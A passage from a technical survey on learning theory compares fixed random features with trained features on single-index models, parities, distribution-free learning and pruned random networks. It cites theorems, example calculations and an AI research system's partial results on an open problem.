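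A combination of r features with moderate coefficients therefore has almost no correlation with a typical wave. The wave's mean square is at least 1/6, so the combination's error must be about that large too. If the features could fit every ReLU neuron with weight vector w very closely, adding up the fits for the 6d² neurons in the wave would reproduce the wave. That is impossible, so the features cannot fit at least one of those neurons that closely. The direction of w doesn't matter because the rows of W are equally likely to point in any direction. Multiplying the neuron by d² magnifies a very small error to 1/50 and increases the length of the weight vector from d to d³.

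Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the coefficients was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues removed it, proving that for some neuron with weights of order d³ and a bias of order d⁴, the number of features must be exponential, however large the coefficients are. Their argument uses only the dimension of the features' span. If there are t nearly orthogonal waves and fewer than t/2 features, at least half of the dimensions that the waves occupy lie outside that span, whatever the coefficients.

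The theorem still involves large weights, which affect how it should be read. With 100 inputs, the weight vector has length one million, so w·x is typically in the hundreds of thousands, yet the permitted squared error is 1/50. Dividing everything by d³ gives an equivalent statement for a weight vector of length 1, with a permitted squared error of 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem is therefore consistent with the degree count for a ReLU neuron, in which 30 million random neurons left an error of about 2 per cent. The share of a ReLU above degree k shrinks only like k^(−3/2), so very high accuracy requires fitting very high degrees. Random features can approximate a neuron roughly, but they cannot fit it precisely with reasonable resources.

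Training the hidden weights avoids the problem, because a neuron has only d weights and they can be recovered from its linear part. For a neuron without a bias, y = max(0, w·x), and the average of yx over the data is exactly w/2. Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient descent learns single neurons under Gaussian inputs. Those proofs usually leave out the bias, but Yehudai and Shamir expect this to be a minor matter.

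Training does not, however, learn the waves the proof relies on, even though each wave is itself a depth-2 ReLU network of moderate size. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, find that, for Gaussian inputs, gradient methods need a number of gradient evaluations exponential in the smaller of d and the squared length of w to learn smooth periodic functions of w·x. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, explain this by proving that, for a given input distribution, an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a class of functions if and only if some kernel can approximate every function in it slightly better than a trivial predictor does. Feature learning therefore needs a weak fit to start from, which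 it can then make accurate.

### What one gradient step does to random weights

One can see how this happens in the first step of training. For squared error and a network whose initial output is close to zero, the gradient for hidden neuron j is proportional to its output weight aⱼ times E[yσ′(wⱼ·x)x]. With Gaussian inputs, labels that average zero and random weight vectors of length about 1, this is roughly

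s₀E[yx] + s₁E[y(wⱼ·x)x],

where s₀ and s₁ depend only on the activation. The vector E[yx] is the linear part of the target and is the same for every neuron. It usually dominates, so the step moves all the neurons along one line, by amounts that depend on their output weights.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed how much one gradient step on the hidden weights helps when the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons grow in proportion. After the step, they fitted the output layer to fresh data by ridge regression. In this setting, fixed random features learn only the linear part of the target. If the step size stays constant as the network widens, the new features improve on the random ones but still cannot beat the best linear predictor. If the step size grows like the square root of the width (a hundred times larger for 10,000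 neurons), the network can beat the best linear predictor for some targets that depend on one direction of the input. It then also outperforms a wide range of kernels, including its own tangent kernel at the start of training.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, made use of the smaller term, E[y(wⱼ·x)x]. Their targets are polynomials of degree p that depend on only r of the d directions in the input space. The algorithm has four steps:

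1. Fit a linear function to the data and subtract it from the labels, so that the common vector E[yx] disappears.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with a weight penalty that exactly erases their initial values.
3. Draw new random biases.
4. Train only the output layer.

After step 2, neuron j's weight vector is approximately a multiple of Hwⱼ, where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the input distribution. The target does not change in irrelevant directions, so multiplying by H turns each random wⱼ into a random vector in the span of the r relevant directions. The last step is therefore random-features regression in r dimensions instead of d. The method needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples, while kernel methods need dᵖ. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and degree p = 4, this is about two million examples instead of a trillion. To learn another polynomial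 in the same directions, one can keep the hidden weights and retrain the output layer on about rᵖ examples, regardless of d.

The result requires H to have rank r, so that it captures every relevant direction. Damian and colleagues proved that a condition of this kind is necessary. They constructed polynomials of degree p in a single hidden direction for which correlational queries need a tolerance of about d^(−p/4) or finer. If the tolerance is taken to be the sampling error, gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples.

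### How hard it is to find one direction

A single-index model is a target of the form g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector. Examples include a ReLU neuron and the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ with x₁ replaced by u·x. For Gaussian inputs, how hard it is to find u by gradient descent depends on the information exponent p, the lowest degree above zero at which g has a Hermite component. The exponent is 1 for a ReLU neuron, 2 for z² − 1, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

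A rough calculation shows how the number of examples needed grows with p. A random weight vector of length 1 starts with an overlap of about 1/√d with u. If p is 2 or more, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to this overlap raised to the power p − 1, which is d^(−(p−1)/2). Averaging n examples leaves noise of about 1/√n in the same direction, so the signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about d^(p−1). *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the same rate for p above 2, ignoring logarithms, when stochastic gradient descent uses each example once. Correlational queries allow a better rate of d^(p/2), and *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes a variant of stochastic gradient descent that reaches it by smoothing the loss.

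Correlational queries use the label unchanged, while other methods can transform it first. For the cubic, a label is above 2 only if u·x is above 2. This happens in about 2.3 per cent of examples, and the average of their inputs points along u. Thresholding the labels therefore turns a problem with information exponent 3 into one with exponent 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For a polynomial, it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise.

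Ordinary training can apply such a transformation by accident. Suppose it uses the same example twice in a row. The first update shifts a neuron's weighted sum on that example by an amount proportional to the label. In the second update, the slope of the activation depends on the shifted sum, so the gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label. The table shows the effect for the cubic z³ − 3z in a hidden direction, ignoring constants and logarithms.

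| Learner | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all directions alike | d³ | 1 billion |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once | d² | 1 million |
| Best rate for correlational queries | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used twice | d | 1,000 |

No method can do better than order d, according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), because u has d unknown coordinates. The same paper gives a lower bound of d^(s/2) for statistical query algorithms, where s is the generative exponent. For polynomials, s is at most 2, so this bound is no higher than order d, but s is larger for some other functions g.

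Earlier lower bounds for gradient descent assumed small steps and kept every weight vector at length 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that standard stochastic gradient descent also needs about d^(p−1) steps, or d steps if p is 1. For even targets such as quadratics, no transformation of the labels can lower the exponent below 2, and using each example once takes about d log d examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that computing every gradient on the whole dataset needs fewer examples for these targets. *From Information to Generative Exponent* adds that the learning rate, as well as the reuse of examples, can determine which of the two exponents applies.

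All these rates assume that the inputs are centred on zero. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, proved that a small random shift in the mean of the inputs makes any Gaussian single-index model as easy to learn as a linear function. If the shift changes the average of u·x from 0 to s, the average slope of the cubic z³ − 3z changes from 0 to 3s², so the target acquires a linear part that shows up in the gradient. The hard cases depend on an exact symmetry that real data would seldom have. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the information exponent also stops being a useful guide if the learner can influence which inputs it sees.

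### Learning one input at a time

If a target depends on several inputs, its simpler parts can lead gradient descent to the others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d uniform ones:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either the sum or the single product. Gradient descent on a wide depth-2 network can learn the sum, but not the single product, from a number of examples proportional to d.

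The gradient for input i's weight is proportional to E[yσ′(w·x)xᵢ]. If the hidden weights start near zero, the slope σ′ is nearly constant, so only inputs that correlate with the label on their own have a noticeable gradient. In the sum, z₁ is such an input. Once its weight has grown, the slope varies with z₁, and the average of z₁z₂ × z₁ × z₂ is 1, so the weight of z₂ starts to grow too. The slope then varies with z₁z₂, and the weight of z₃ grows in turn. With z₁z₂z₃ alone, no input has a noticeable gradient at the start.

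The general condition is that the target's products can be ordered so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared before. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ satisfies it, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ introduces two inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for learning with order d examples in their setting. It is also sufficient, except for some choices of coefficients that a random choice avoids with probability 1. Their network uses the 1/m output scaling, so its training is not lazy. If the number of relevant inputs grows slowly with d, gradient descent still needs only polynomially many examples, while linear methods need more than polynomially many.

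### Parities under biased inputs

A single parity has no simpler parts to learn first, but the input distribution can reveal which bits matter. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, study the parity of k out of n bits, where k is odd. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are uniform. Since k is odd, the label in this second half equals the common value of the relevant bits. Over the whole dataset, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none. The first gradient step gives some neurons large weights on the relevant bits and near-zero weights on the others, after which the output layer can fit the parity.

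Fixed features do not benefit in the same way. Daniely and Malach measure the error with the hinge loss, which is 0 for a confident correct answer and 1 for the output 0. For any N features with values between −1 and 1, and output weights whose squares sum to at most B², some parity has a loss of at least 1/2 − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2). Fixed features can do well on the half of the data that reveals the relevant bits, but they fail on the uniform half unless N or B is exponential in k.

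The guarantee for gradient descent, however, requires k to be at most of order n^(1/10). Ignoring the constant, even a parity of three bits would need 59,049 input bits, so the theorem describes growth rates rather than networks of ordinary size. The distribution also makes the task much easier, because the relevant bits all agree with one another in half of the examples and could be found without looking at the labels.

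Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested the role of the inputs by removing their helpful structure. In their model, each input is a mixture of patterns, and a few of these patterns determine the label. When each relevant pattern correlates with the label, gradient descent on a depth-2 network learns the task, whereas fixed features again need exponential size or exponentially large weights. If every pattern appears independently with probability 1/2, no efficient statistical query algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing. The architecture and labelling rules are the same in both cases, so training must succeed because of the structure of the inputs.

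A milder kind of help keeps the bits independent but makes +1 more likely than −1. If each bit has mean μ, the covariance between a relevant bit and the parity of k bits is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²), while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. If 75 per cent of the bits are +1, μ is 0.5. For k = 5 the covariance is then 0.047, and several thousand examples are enough to pick out the relevant bits among a hundred. At 55 per cent the covariance falls to 0.0001, which takes more than a billion examples to detect reliably, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

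*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that fully connected networks trained to learn a parity on strongly biased bits quickly reach zero training loss but still make errors on uniform bits. With 100 bits, a biased example typically has 75 positive bits, give or take 4, while a uniform one has about 50, so the training data contains almost nothing like a uniform example. The paper proposes a curriculum that starts with biased examples and then moves to uniform ones.

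### Parities under uniform inputs

Without such help, parities remain hard for gradient descent too. The gradient contains correlations between the label and functions that do not depend on the hidden set S, so the counting argument that limits fixed features also applies to these correlations. If such a function has mean square 1, its squared correlation with a parity of five bits out of 100, averaged over all such parities, is at most 1/75,287,520. The typical correlation is therefore about 0.0001 or less, and detecting it above the sampling noise takes tens of millions of examples. By Zhao's version of this argument, a statistical query with a tolerance of 0.001 can detect at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits.

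Training can still bring a modest saving. To learn a parity of k bits, a fully connected network with rotation-invariant random initial weights should need about d^(k−1) gradient steps, each on a new example, whereas the counting bound requires about dᵏ fixed features. According to the review of the evidence in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the d^(k−1) rate is still a conjectured lower bound, proved only under particular assumptions, such as noisy gradients of the exact average loss.

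Statistical query bounds show only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not why training also fails on a particular parity known in advance, such as the product of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir explained this failure for depth-2 ReLU networks with Gaussian initial weights. They study gradient descent on the exact average loss, with Gaussian noise added to each step and a loss that rewards correlation between the network's output and the parity. If the number of bits in the parity, k, is large enough, the correlation is almost certainly below e^(−k/18) after any moderate number of steps. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, noise of standard deviation 1 and a million steps, k must be at least about 2,440. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities.

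Their proof relies on the random start. For a Gaussian weight vector w, the squared correlation between a parity of k bits and the indicator of w·x > 0 averages less than 6e^(−k/4). The gradient is therefore tiny for almost all weights, and the noise makes training nearly a random walk. Some weight vectors do have a useful gradient, such as the one that is 1 on the relevant bits and 0 elsewhere, for which the correlation shrinks only polynomially with k. But a random start almost never lands near such a vector.

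Learning can be hard even when bad local minima are not the obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model made of small tables arranged in a binary tree, which can represent the parity of all n bits exactly. When the model is trained on parity, the loss has no spurious local minimum of minimum norm, and a downhill path exists even from the point where every table entry is 1/2. But any downhill path from that point has order at least n/2, which means that the loss initially falls no faster than the distance travelled raised to the power n/2. With 100 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 could lower the loss by about 10⁻⁵⁰.

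Elementary algebra still finds the hidden set from a number of noiseless examples proportional to d, but it fails when the labels are noisy. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm learns noisy parities of k uniform bits in time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

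## Does the advantage of trained features survive when inputs may follow any distribution?

Most of the known advantages of trained features depend on the distribution of the inputs. For example, gradient descent can pick out the relevant bits of a parity if the inputs are biased, but not if they are uniform. In distribution-free learning, the designer must fix the architecture, step sizes and weight distribution before an adversary chooses any target in the class and any input distribution, including the uniform one. The adversary does not choose the random weights, which the learner uses as its features or its starting point. If a network can learn every target in a class even under these conditions, the class might be so simple that fixed features would do just as well.

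There was reason to suspect that the advantage depends on the input distribution. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent kernel does noticeably better than guessing. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) lists 19 earlier papers that prove an advantage for trained features, each under a particular input distribution. One of them, *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), shows that a three-layer network can learn a certain class of functions under any distribution, but Barzilai counts its advantage over kernels as distribution-specific.

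### Random features drawn from the class itself

Karchmer and Malach (2025) proved a formal version of this suspicion in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*. Suppose mini-batch gradient descent trains a model with p weights for T steps, rounding each gradient entry to a multiple of c, and reaches a small squared error for every target in a class and every input distribution. Then, for any prior (a probability distribution over the targets in the class), all but a small share of the targets drawn from it are close to linear combinations of random features, and the number of features is at most polynomial in Tp/c². The features are other functions from the same class, drawn from the same prior, rather than randomly weighted neurons. Karchmer and Malach interpret the result as a limit on distribution-free gradient descent, not as a recommendation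 of random features.

The proof first replaces gradient descent with statistical queries. Each step uses p averages, one per weight, so Tp queries with a tolerance of c/8 can replace all T steps of training. This requires a batch size well above 1/c². At ten bits of precision, that is more than a million examples per batch. Some minimum batch size is necessary, because gradient descent with small enough batches can simulate an algebraic method that learns parities. Under uniform inputs no two parities are correlated, so the next step of the proof would fail for them.

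That step uses the statistical query dimension of the class, the largest number s for which some input distribution makes s functions in the class almost uncorrelated, with pairwise correlations of at most 1/s. Learning a class with many such functions takes many queries, so for the learner above, s is at most of order Tp/c². A count then shows that functions drawn from the prior are often correlated. If s is 10, any 11 functions include a pair with a correlation above 1/11. Eleven functions form 55 pairs, so two random functions are correlated to this degree with a probability of at least 1/55. Targets that are rarely correlated to this degree with a random function must be uncommon, because the same count applies to a prior restricted to them. Karchmer and Malach prove this less directly, using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something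 together. Their version guarantees an advantage over guessing of order 1/s⁸, with a probability of order 1/s⁸.

Boosting then combines weak predictors into a strong one. The AdaBoost algorithm finds a feature that predicts the target slightly better than chance, gives more weight to the inputs that feature gets wrong, and repeats the search under the new weights. The final predictor is a weighted vote, which is a linear combination of the features found. It needs about s¹⁶ weak predictors, and finding each one takes about s⁸ random draws, so the total is about s²⁴ random features. This bound is polynomial in s, but for s = 10 it is 10²⁴.

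Karchmer and Malach call the number of features needed the *average probabilistic dimension complexity*. For a given prior, error ε and share δ, it is the smallest d for which some distribution over lists of d features works for all but a share δ of the targets. The feature distribution works for a target if, for every input distribution, the best linear combination of the features has an expected error of at most ε.

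The boosting step leaves a gap between the proof and this definition. The argument about correlated pairs shows that, for each input distribution, most targets have a weak predictor. But the exceptions may differ from one distribution to the next, and AdaBoost's new weights depend on the target. Boosting therefore needs a stronger statement, that the same large majority of targets have weak predictors under every distribution, and the published argument does not justify the step from the weaker statement to the stronger one.

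It can matter a great deal whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the target. Suppose each target is +1 on its own small random set of inputs and −1 elsewhere. Under any distribution chosen in advance, always answering −1 is nearly right for most targets. But an adversary who knows the target can put half the weight on its set, and a handful of features cannot pick out thousands of unrelated sets. The result securely establishes only that, for an input distribution chosen in advance, most targets have a noticeable correlation with a random function from the class, which is much weaker than a close approximation.

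### The open problem of 2026

At the Conference on Learning Theory, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed a similar question about exact representation in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest number of fixed features that lets a linear classifier represent every function in the class exactly. The features may be random or designed, but they must be the same for every target, and only the output weights may change.

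Feldman and colleagues asked whether this number must be small if a class is learnable to an error below 1/4 under every input distribution. For stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network with S weights and T steps, the proposed bound is a constant times TS, which is roughly the training time. For a learner that makes q statistical queries of tolerance τ, it is a constant times q/τ². The question covers only natural, or "benign", networks, because a network built to simulate algebra could learn parities, whose dimension complexity is exponential, and the answer would then clearly be no.

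*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that tried to prove that such limits exist. Its language-model agents formulate theorems, write proofs and review one another's work. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved the limits only under extra assumptions. One theorem covers depth-2 networks without biases and odd targets, which change sign whenever all the inputs do. If such a network learns a class of these targets with an error below 1/(2n + 2) for n inputs, or about 0.5 per cent for 100 inputs, then a linear classifier on the raw inputs can represent every target in the class. This is because the odd part of the network's output is linear.

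The system's other theorems assume more of what needed proof. One assumes that, with high probability, no hidden neuron switches on or off for any input during training, which is close to assuming lazy training. The theorem on statistical queries assumes that the learner's possible predictions, averaged over its internal randomness, span a space of polynomial dimension. An AI evaluator gave the best results 5.25 out of 10 for progress on the network question and 3 out of 10 for progress on the query question.

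The answer to the query question is no. In September, Patel (2026) gave a counterexample, found without AI tools, in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. Each input has m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. With m = 10, there are 1,000 bits in ten blocks of 100. Each target has one conjunction per block, an AND of some of the block's bits or their negations, and the label is +1 if at least one conjunction is true. An earlier theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2 to the power c₁m, for some positive constant c₁.

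Patel's learner relies on at least one conjunction being useful on its own. If the two labels are about equally common, some conjunction must be true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. The label is +1 whenever that conjunction is true, so predicting +1 on those inputs and −1 on the rest is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren can find a predictor almost as good within a block of m² bits. The number of queries is exponential in (m²)^(1/3) = m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting can then safely reduce the error because the weak learner works for every target under every distribution, including the reweighted distributions that boosting creates.

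The number of queries is therefore exponential in about m^(2/3), while the dimension complexity is exponential in m. If the blocks use only a small part of a longer input, the number of queries becomes polynomial in the input's length, but the dimension complexity still grows faster than any polynomial. So the learner must violate the assumption in VALG's theorem on statistical queries. Patel notes that larger gaps were already known for learners that know the input distribution.

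### A training step that makes neurons count

An algorithm based on statistical queries is not a neural network, and the correspondence between the two is inexact. In October, Barzilai proved that a depth-2 ReLU network can learn the same class. Its hidden neurons form m groups, and each group sees only the bits of one block and their negations. That makes 2m² inputs per group, exactly m² of which are 1. The hidden weights start as small Gaussian numbers, the biases are random over a wide range, and the output weights have equal size and random signs. Training has three steps:

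1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and compute the gradient, adding independent Gaussian noise to every neuron's bias for every example.
2. Move each hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leave it alone if its gradient is zero. Discard the noise.
3. Keep the hidden layer fixed and train the output weights by stochastic gradient descent on new examples.

Because of the noise, each neuron responds to its own random subset of the batch. A neuron with a positive output weight may respond to only a few examples, all labelled +1. Step 2 then adds 1 to its weight on every coordinate that is 1 in at least one of these examples and leaves its other weights unchanged. Every new example has exactly m² ones in the block, so the neuron now counts how many of them are at coordinates that were 0 in all of those few examples, and its weighted sum falls by 1 for each.

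For example, suppose a block of four bits has the conjunction "x₁ and not x₂", and a neuron responded to the examples 1011 and 1000, which both satisfy it. Of the eight inputs (four bits and their negations), only "not x₁" and "x₂" are 0 in both examples, so the neuron counts how many of the conjunction's two conditions a new input violates. If it had responded only to 1011, it would also have counted "not x₃" and "not x₄", which don't violate the conjunction. Barzilai proved that, whatever the input distribution, about 2m^(2/3) well-chosen examples from the batch are enough to limit these irrelevant counts. Neurons that respond to only these examples are extremely rare, so the hidden layer must be wide enough to contain some by chance.

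The output layer has to turn the counts into a function that is 1 if there are no violations and close to 0 if there are any. A polynomial of degree about √r, up to logarithmic factors, can do this for up to r violations. The trained neurons still contain their small random initial weights, which supply this polynomial as ordinary random features would. The required width is exponential in the degree. A conjunction can have as many as m² violations, so the polynomial alone would need a degree of about m, which would bring the width back to the level of the lower bound for fixed features.

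The counters reduce the degree by making the function zero wherever the count exceeds a cutoff r, so the polynomial only has to deal with smaller counts. But a lower cutoff takes counters based on more examples, about m²/r of them, and the width is also exponential in that number. The two costs balance when r is about m^(4/3), since √r and m²/r are then both m^(2/3). The total training time is at most

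exp(C m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))

for an expected error of at most ε, where C is a constant. The settings depend only on m and ε, so they work for every target in the class and every input distribution.

### Exact representation and approximation

Barzilai's theorem would be compatible with Karchmer and Malach's even if theirs held exactly as stated. For the class of block conjunctions, the network's training time is exponential in about m^(2/3), and raising it to the 24th power only multiplies the exponent by 24. Karchmer and Malach's bound on the number of random features would therefore also be exponential in about m^(2/3). That many features could approximate most of the targets, even though representing all of them exactly takes at least 2^(c₁m) features.

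Exact representation can require far more features than approximation. In 2020 Kamath and colleagues found a class of functions of n bits whose dimension complexity is exponential in n^(1/4). On the order of n⁴/ε random features can nevertheless approximate each function to an expected error of ε under every input distribution. Karchmer and Malach describe a class for which the number of random features needed for most targets does not grow with n. Its functions are mostly sparse, like the ones with small random sets above, so this result appears to hold only for input distributions that do not depend on the target.

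A high dimension complexity therefore does not prevent fixed features from predicting well. Exact representation requires a single setting of the output weights to be correct on every input, whereas a learner can choose different output weights for each input distribution and make a few errors under each. Barzilai's theorem shows that dimension complexity is not a lower bound on the training time of networks, but it does not show whether fixed features could reach an error of 10 per cent on the same class with as little computation as the network.

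### How large and how natural is the separation?

Barzilai shows that, for a network with a time budget of R, the dimension complexity can be at least R raised to a power proportional to (log R)^(1/3). This eventually exceeds any polynomial in R, so it rules out an upper bound of TS, or even (TS)¹⁰⁰. But the exponent grows slowly, doubling only when log R increases eightfold. By contrast, for parities under uniform inputs, the known gaps between fixed features and the best algorithms are exponential.

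The proven separation also begins only at very large sizes, because of the squared logarithm in the network's training time. If all the unstated constants are 1 and ε is 0.1, the upper bound for the network falls below the lower bound for fixed features only when m exceeds about 330 million, which corresponds to more than 10²⁵ input bits. The actual advantage may begin at much smaller sizes, but the theorem gives no evidence of one at practical sizes.

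It is debatable whether the network and its training are natural. Dividing the neurons into blocks builds in knowledge of which bits can occur together in a conjunction. The comparison is still fair, because the lower bound covers every fixed feature map, including those designed with the same knowledge. But the theorem does not cover ordinary fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues state the open problem for such networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and on that reading Barzilai has solved a variant of it.

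Theorists often add noise or train one layer at a time to simplify their proofs, but this proof depends on the noise, which gives each neuron its own small set of examples to respond to. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without added noise, can achieve a comparable separation under every input distribution.

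## How much can be done by training or selecting only part of a random network?

Training changes all the hidden weights in Barzilai's network and none in random-features methods. Other methods keep most of the random weights and either delete some of them or train a small part of the network. In these methods, the random weights are always in the learner's network. The main theorems on deleting weights hold for every input of bounded size, no matter who chooses the inputs. The other results use standard datasets, simple synthetic tasks or inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

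### Good networks inside random ones

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found accurate image classifiers in random networks without changing any of the weights. Their algorithm, edge-popup, scores each weight. Each layer uses only its highest-scoring weights, such as the top 30 per cent, and treats the others as zero.

Gradient descent then adjusts the scores. Suppose a weight w carries the output z of one neuron to another, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's weighted sum. Each step changes the weight's score by −ηgzw, where η is the step size, so the score rises if the contribution zw would lower the loss. Gradient descent updates the scores of deleted weights in the same way, so those weights can return later.

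The largest test trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, used Wide ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 69 million weights. Within each layer, all the weights had the same size and random signs. Keeping the best-scoring 30 per cent of the weights gave an accuracy of 73.3 per cent, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as were kept. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1 per cent. With Gaussian weights, the selected network reached only 68 per cent.

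Only the weight values in these networks are random. Recording which 30 per cent of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, so the selection has ample capacity to fit the data. On the smaller CIFAR-10 image dataset, accuracy was highest when the network kept between 30 and 70 per cent of its weights, the range with the most possible selections.

Selection also works for language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a single random layer for a whole translation network, selecting different weights from it at each level. With word representations taken from a trained model, the network scored 34.1 and 25.2 on two benchmarks, which was 98 and 92 per cent of a trained transformer's score. Without them, it scored 29.5 and 17.3.

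### Building one weight from several random ones

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a large enough random network contains a good approximation to any target network of a given size. The proof approximates the target one weight at a time. Suppose an input x contributes wx to a neuron in the target. In the random network, x reaches the corresponding neuron through an extra layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron i in this layer, with incoming weight uᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ, contributes vᵢ max(0, uᵢx).

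When uᵢ is positive, this contribution is vᵢuᵢx for positive x and zero for negative x. If we keep a group of these neurons whose products vᵢuᵢ add up to w, together they contribute wx for every positive x. A second group with negative uᵢ can contribute wx for every negative x in the same way.

Malach and colleagues used one neuron from each group. A random product lands within ε of w only about once in 1/ε tries, so high accuracy takes a great many neurons. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues instead added several products to approximate w in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020).

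For example, let w be 0.34 and let the available products be 0.83, −0.46, 0.21, −0.72, 0.58 and −0.09. The closest single product is 0.21, which misses by 0.13. But −0.46 + 0.21 + 0.58 = 0.33, which misses by only 0.01. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and 20 numbers have more than a million. Each additional number doubles the count, so the best error typically shrinks exponentially. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, with high probability, on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers are enough to come within ε of any w between −0.5 and 0.5.

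The same idea works for whole networks. Consider all target networks with L layers of n neurons in which no layer's weights can lengthen the vector it receives. A random network with 2L layers and a width of about

C n log(n²L/ε)

contains an approximation to every one of them, with probability at least 1 − ε, where C is a constant. The error is at most ε on every input of length up to 1. For ten layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 16. Making the error a hundred times smaller raises it only to about 21.

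Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently found a similar construction in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*. They draw the weights from a distribution that favours small values and build w from a large piece and successively finer corrections, roughly like a binary expansion. For ten layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, their bound is 630 random neurons per target weight, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ from the first theorem.

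A counting argument shows that the logarithm is unavoidable. A random network with N weights has at most 2ᴺ subnetworks. A layer of n² target weights has roughly (1/ε)^(n²) settings that differ by more than ε, so N must be at least of order n² log(1/ε). Specifying which weights to keep therefore takes as much information as specifying the target's weights to the required precision.

### Why selection is not easier than learning

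Finding a suitable subnetwork is feasible if we already know the target network's weights. Pensia and colleagues first had to train a target network, which recognised handwritten digits with 97.19 per cent accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, they generated about 21 random numbers and used an optimisation program to choose the subset that best approximated the weight. This took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the resulting subnetwork was as accurate as the target.

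An algorithm given only labelled examples has no target weights to imitate. Malach and colleagues proved that a random depth-3 network of polynomial size contains an approximation to any given depth-2 network with bounded weights. So an efficient method that always found the best subnetwork would learn depth-2 networks under every input distribution, which is impossible under the assumptions behind the hardness theorems. After suitable rescaling, the random network also contains the decryption networks from the cryptographic proofs. Edge-popup works well on photographs but, like ordinary gradient descent, cannot succeed on every target.

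The result also depends on whether one deletes individual weights or whole neurons. Deleting some of a neuron's incoming weights changes the function it computes, so it is a form of feature learning even though the remaining weights keep their random values. Deleting whole neurons from a depth-2 network leaves the remaining features unchanged. Malach and colleagues proved that neuron deletion in this setting is equivalent to training the output layer on random features, up to a polynomial difference in width. It therefore has the same difficulty approximating a single ReLU neuron precisely as random features do.

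### Training only scales and shifts

Batch normalisation (BatchNorm), a common component of image networks, standardises each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of examples. It then multiplies the feature by a trainable scale γ and adds a trainable shift β. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all other weights at their random starting values and trained only each feature's γ and β.

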